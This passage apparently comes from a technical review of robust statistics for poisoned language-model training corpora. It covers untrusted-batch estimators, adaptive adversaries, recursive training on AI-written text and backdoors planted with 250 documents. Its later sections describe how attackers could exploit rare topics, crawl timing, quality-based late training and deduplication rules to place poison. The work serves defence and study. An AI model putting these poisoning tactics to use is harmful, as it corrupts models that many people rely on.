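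Each source supplies a batch of at least b observations. A share of at least 1−ε of the sources are honest and draw their observations independently from distributions within a distance γ of the target. The other sources may submit anything, even after reading all the honest batches. The model therefore allows poisoned documents to depend both on each other and on the clean data. Qiao and Valiant construct an estimator with an error of order

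γ + ε/√b,

and prove that no method can reliably get below 2γ + ε/√(2b), even with an unlimited number of sources. (Both use the L¹ distance, which is twice the total variation distance.)

Coin tosses illustrate where the factor 1/√b comes from. Suppose every source reports 100 tosses of the same fair coin, and 1 percent of the sources are malicious. If the statistician pools all the tosses, the malicious sources can report nothing but heads and raise the estimated probability of heads by 0.005. But honest sources hardly ever report more than 65 heads in 100, so a report of all heads stands out. To avoid detection, a malicious source has to keep its fraction of heads within ordinary chance variation, about 0.05 from one half. Together, the malicious sources can then raise the estimate by only about 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

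The original estimator is impractical because it estimates the probability of every set of values, and v values have 2^v sets. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed whole number t ≥ 4, with an error of order γ + ε^(1−1/t)·√(t/b). According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), the estimator from *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) needs about v/ε² sources, up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) gives the target error for identical honest sources as ε√(log(1/ε)/b), slightly above the lower bound.

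To use these methods, a corpus builder would first have to record the source of every document and keep that record through filtering and deduplication. The number of sources required is a bigger obstacle. Even for the distribution of a single token from a vocabulary of v = 50,000, with b = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, Qiao and Valiant's bound requires about (v + b)/ε² sources, or 60 billion ignoring constants. Common Crawl's link graph has about 90 million domains.

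Grouping by source also requires honest sources to resemble each other. A method that ignores sources already achieves a contamination error of order ε, so grouping helps only if γ is smaller than ε. A recipe site and a legal database differ by far more than 0.001. The approach is therefore better suited to narrow questions on which honest sites should agree, such as which word completes a stock phrase, than to estimating the distribution of all text.

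Finally, ε is now the share of bad sources, and Qiao and Valiant's theorem requires it to be below 1/900. Domains are cheap, so one owner can hold many, and the Pravda network had more than 190. A builder would therefore have to group domains by owner, which is harder than reading a page's address. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) describes recent work on estimating averages that relaxes another assumption. It allows honest batches to have different means and to contain some corrupted data, as the pages of a reputable site with an open comment section can.

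A simpler use of source records is to decide how to divide the data. This would help methods like that of Schwank and colleagues, which takes a median of block averages. Suppose an attacker has captured one of the 100 large sites in the earlier example. If the builder shuffles the corpus into 100 blocks, each block receives about 100 of the 10,000 poisoned documents, and no clean block remains. If the builder instead puts each site in its own block, 99 blocks stay clean, and the median is close to the clean average, provided that honest sites have similar averages. A vote among separately trained models could also assign documents to models by site, and its certificate would then be measured in captured sites instead of documents.

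### An attacker who has read the corpus

Common Crawl's archives and several finished training corpora are public, so an attacker can study them. But the attacker must publish poisoned documents before the next crawl, and so can study only earlier samples, not the one developers will use. An attacker who buys lapsed domains that appear in a published list of image addresses is closer to a fully adaptive adversary, because the list is already fixed.

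An adversary who sees the sample can manipulate some procedures much more easily than one who doesn't. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test that accepts a sample of coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adversary who has to choose the coin's bias in advance can hardly change the probability of acceptance, which is about 1 percent for a large sample. An adversary who sees the tosses can always force acceptance by changing at most 50 of them, even in a sample of a million.

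Nobody would use such a test, and Blanc and colleagues prove that adaptivity hardly matters for statistical query algorithms, a broad class of more sensible procedures. These algorithms use only the averages of chosen functions, not individual observations, and must work as long as each average is accurate to within some tolerance. With enough data, such an algorithm behaves almost the same whether or not the adversary has seen the sample, and this holds for all the standard types of corruption.

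Their other theorem covers every algorithm but only one type of corruption, in which the adversary adds points. The defence is subsampling. The statistician collects a much larger sample than the algorithm needs, lets the adversary corrupt it, and runs the algorithm on n points chosen at random. The adversary cannot tailor the poison to those points without knowing which ones they will be. If X is the set of possible observations and τ is the permitted change in the algorithm's behaviour, a sample of order

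n⁴ · log|X| / τ²

is enough. Blanc and colleagues also mention a method for selecting relevant variables that fails against an adaptive adversary and succeeds against an oblivious one. By their theorem, subsampling would repair it.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) extends the result to all types of corruption, including removal and replacement, with a sample of order n⁴(ln d)²/τ⁴, where d is the number of possible results of corrupting a single observation. For pure removal, d is 2 because each observation is either kept or removed, so the bound does not depend on the size of X.

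Part of their proof shows why adapting to the sample stops helping the adversary. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary can look at the sample and flip the tosses that show the rarer side, so that all of them match. The result is all heads half the time and all tails otherwise. No single biased coin produces this, but an oblivious adversary can do so by picking at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Blanc and Valiant prove that after subsampling, every adaptive strategy has approximately the same effect as some random choice between oblivious strategies. An algorithm that withstands each of those oblivious strategies also withstands a random choice between them.

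The theorem also covers adversaries between the two extremes. One chooses all the bad points jointly without seeing the clean sample, as a coordinated campaign might. Another, called malicious noise, chooses each bad point knowing all earlier observations but no later ones, much like an attacker who has read past crawls. After subsampling, neither has much advantage over an adversary who adds independent outliers, as in Huber's model.

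The general guarantee, however, requires too many samples to be practical for text. If X is the set of possible 1,024-token documents with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log|X| is about 11,000. With τ = 0.1 and constants ignored, even the smaller bound, for an adversary who only adds documents, then requires about 10¹⁸ documents to protect an algorithm that uses 1,000. The subsample could contain only about seven of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix.

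### Where seeing the sample helps

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider the task of estimating the size of an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to M, up to a constant factor, using values drawn uniformly from that subset. About √M observations are enough against an oblivious adversary who removes data, but about M are needed against an adaptive one. If M is one million, the sample grows from roughly a thousand observations to a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In a small sample, most of the information about the subset's size is in the few values that occur twice, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

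*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* finds a gap in a more common problem. The statistician has to decide whether a bell-shaped distribution in D dimensions is centred at zero or at a point at least a distance α away. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an adaptive adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of the data makes this require

max( √D/α², Dε²/α⁴ )

observations. With D = one million, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about a million, compared with about 215,000 against an oblivious adversary and 100,000 on clean data. The gap remains if the adaptive adversary may only add points, so it doesn't come from the power to delete.

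The same paper reports no difference between the two adversaries for the closely related task of estimating the centre. It also gives strong evidence that the gap in testing disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time, because these appear to need the larger sample even under Huber contamination. Keeping training data secret could be a partial defence where a gap exists, but Blanc and Valiant's theorem limits how much this can help.

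Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a class of distributions that a statistician can learn when an oblivious adversary adds data, but that no amount of data is enough to learn when the adversary is adaptive. The equivalence theorems do not apply to this class because its data can take infinitely many values, which makes log|X| infinite. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived.

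How a learner treats conflicting labels can also shrink the difference between adding and replacing data. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) considers classifiers that discard any example that appears with two different labels. An adversary can make such a classifier drop a clean example by adding a copy with the wrong label. Therefore, if the classifier withstands malicious noise at a given rate, it also withstands an adversary who replaces examples at any fixed rate below half that rate.

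For the density estimates discussed earlier, assuming that poisoned documents are independent of the clean data is often harmless. A linear estimator averages one term per observation, so an attacker who adds m observations to make a total of n can shift the estimate by at most m/n times the largest possible difference between two terms. This bound holds however much of the clean data the attacker has seen. The rates for linear estimators under arbitrary contamination therefore also hold against an attacker who adapts to the clean data but can only add to it. Linear estimators are already optimal under total variation and Wasserstein loss. The argument does not cover thresholding estimators, because they are not linear.

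Language models are a harder case. Their training also uses averages, since each step uses the average gradient of a batch, but the theorem on statistical queries covers only algorithms that tolerate errors in those averages. With 155 million documents, the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 has a random error of up to about 0.00004, while 250 poisoned documents can shift it by at most 0.0000016. A model that learns a backdoor from those 250 documents is responding to a shift far smaller than the random error, so the theorem does not protect it.

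An attacker also doesn't need to read the corpus to plant that backdoor. Souly and colleagues generated each poisoned document at random by a fixed procedure, without adapting it to the rest of the training data. These documents were close to independent draws from a single outlier distribution, as in Huber's model, except that their number was fixed. Dependence on the clean data therefore cannot explain why so few of them were enough.

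Reading the corpus would help an attacker more with rare topics. Suppose 1,000 obscure topics have three clean documents each on average. By chance, about 50 will have none in a particular corpus, and on those topics a single false document makes the local contamination fraction 100 percent. An attacker who knows only the averages cannot tell which 50. For a topic with thousands of documents, the count varies so little in relative terms that knowing the exact count gives almost no advantage.

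### Position in the crawl and in training

In Huber's model the order of the observations carries no information, and shuffling the data does not change the results of the estimators built on it. Neural networks learn from batches in sequence, so the order can affect what they learn. Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents at random positions in their main runs.

With 250 documents at random positions, the last tenth of training contains about 25 of them, and rarely fewer than 15 or more than 35. Edits timed to a snapshot could instead put all 250 into a single crawl. But if the developer shuffles all snapshots together before training, the documents end up at random positions again, and the timing affects only how many of them get into the training data.

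If a developer trains on snapshots in date order, or updates an existing model with the newest crawl, the poison arrives in one stretch of training. Olmo 3 used 104 snapshots. If they were equal in size and only one was poisoned, the contamination fraction while the model trained on that snapshot would be 104 times the average for the whole corpus. The poison's effect could then fade during the rest of training, which would be almost the entire run if the poison were in the first snapshot and almost none of it if the poison were in the last. We cannot determine from the main experiments how large this difference would be.

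A document's position in training can also depend on its content. Some developers save their best-rated data for a late stage, so poison with a high quality score would tend to arrive late. When deduplication keeps the newest of several near-duplicates, as it did for Olmo 3, a slightly altered page can replace its earlier clean versions, whereas Huber's adversary cannot replace clean data.

### Text written by earlier models

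Text written by AI depends on clean data, because the models that produce it learned from earlier human writing. It is contamination for a developer who wants to model how people write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

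The estimate comes from a random sample of 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots. The researchers corrected for the AI detectors' error rates, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, where almost every flag had to be a false alarm. The share varies greatly by type of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
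| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |

These figures include pages on which a person used AI only for editing, so they overstate the share of text that models wrote.

If this text were arbitrary contamination with ε = 0.24, the worst-case error in total variation would be at least 0.16, however much data a developer had. But models imitate human writing, unlike the adversary in Huber's model. If their output is within 0.1 of the target distribution in total variation, a mixture of 24 percent model output and 76 percent text from the target is within 0.024 of the target. Repeated training remains a concern because each new model learns the errors of earlier ones and passes them on.

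Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse this loop. In every round, fresh human data and output from the latest model join a growing pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool. Let r be the human share of the new data, and suppose that on n clean observations the model's error would shrink like n^(−q). After t rounds, the error is at most of order

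t^(−min(q, r)),

with an extra logarithmic factor when q and r are equal. The theorem holds for every IPM.

A short calculation shows where the r comes from. If past errors shrank like t^(−c), their average over all rounds is t^(−c)/(1−c). Synthetic text makes up a share 1−r of the pool, so the next model inherits an error of

(1−r)/(1−c) · t^(−c).

This reproduces t^(−c) exactly when c = r. With a human share of 10 percent, the error after 1,000 rounds is still about half its initial value. At r = 0.76 and q = 1/3, it falls to a tenth, as it would on clean data. Clean rates for IPMs are never faster than n^(−1/2), so synthetic text does not slow convergence as long as more than half of the new data is human.

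Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, find the same threshold for estimating a mean. They point out that the learner produces the noise here, so it is neither malicious nor oblivious. If at most half of each round's data is synthetic, the variance of the overall average after t rounds shrinks like 1/t. If a larger share s is synthetic, it shrinks only like t^(−2(1−s)). When all the data after the first round is synthetic, the variance rises to π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first round alone, so it would be better to keep the first estimate and ignore the later data.

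For classification, Amin and colleagues prove that the standard method, which picks the rule that best fits all the data so far, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models. They also construct algorithms whose error goes to zero whatever share of the labels is synthetic, given unlimited computing time. A learner in this setting can consult its own earlier outputs, an advantage that a statistician facing an unknown outlier distribution lacks.

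The loop does not remove poison. Wang, Niu and Li show that if the human data come from a fixed biased distribution, the models converge to that distribution. A Huber mixture is one such distribution, so under steady poisoning at a fraction ε, the models converge to (1−ε)P + εG. If the poisoning stops, synthetic text slows the recovery. Suppose only the first round contains poison, each round adds the same amount of data, and each model reproduces its training data exactly. After ten rounds, the poisoned share is 10 percent of its original level if all the new data is clean human text, and 19 percent if 24 percent of the new data comes from the latest model. This applies more to false claims than to backdoors, because few people will publish a model's response to a trigger they have never seen.

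On the real web, unlike in these models, synthetic text comes from many developers' systems, people choose and edit what they publish, and the synthetic share keeps rising. The threshold of one half also applies to newly added text. The AI share of that text is probably higher than 24 percent, because many pages in a crawl are older than the generative models.

AI-written text also weakens defences that group documents by source. A false statement learned by one popular model can appear on thousands of sites with different owners. A method that counts sites would treat them as independent sources, although they all repeat the same model's output.
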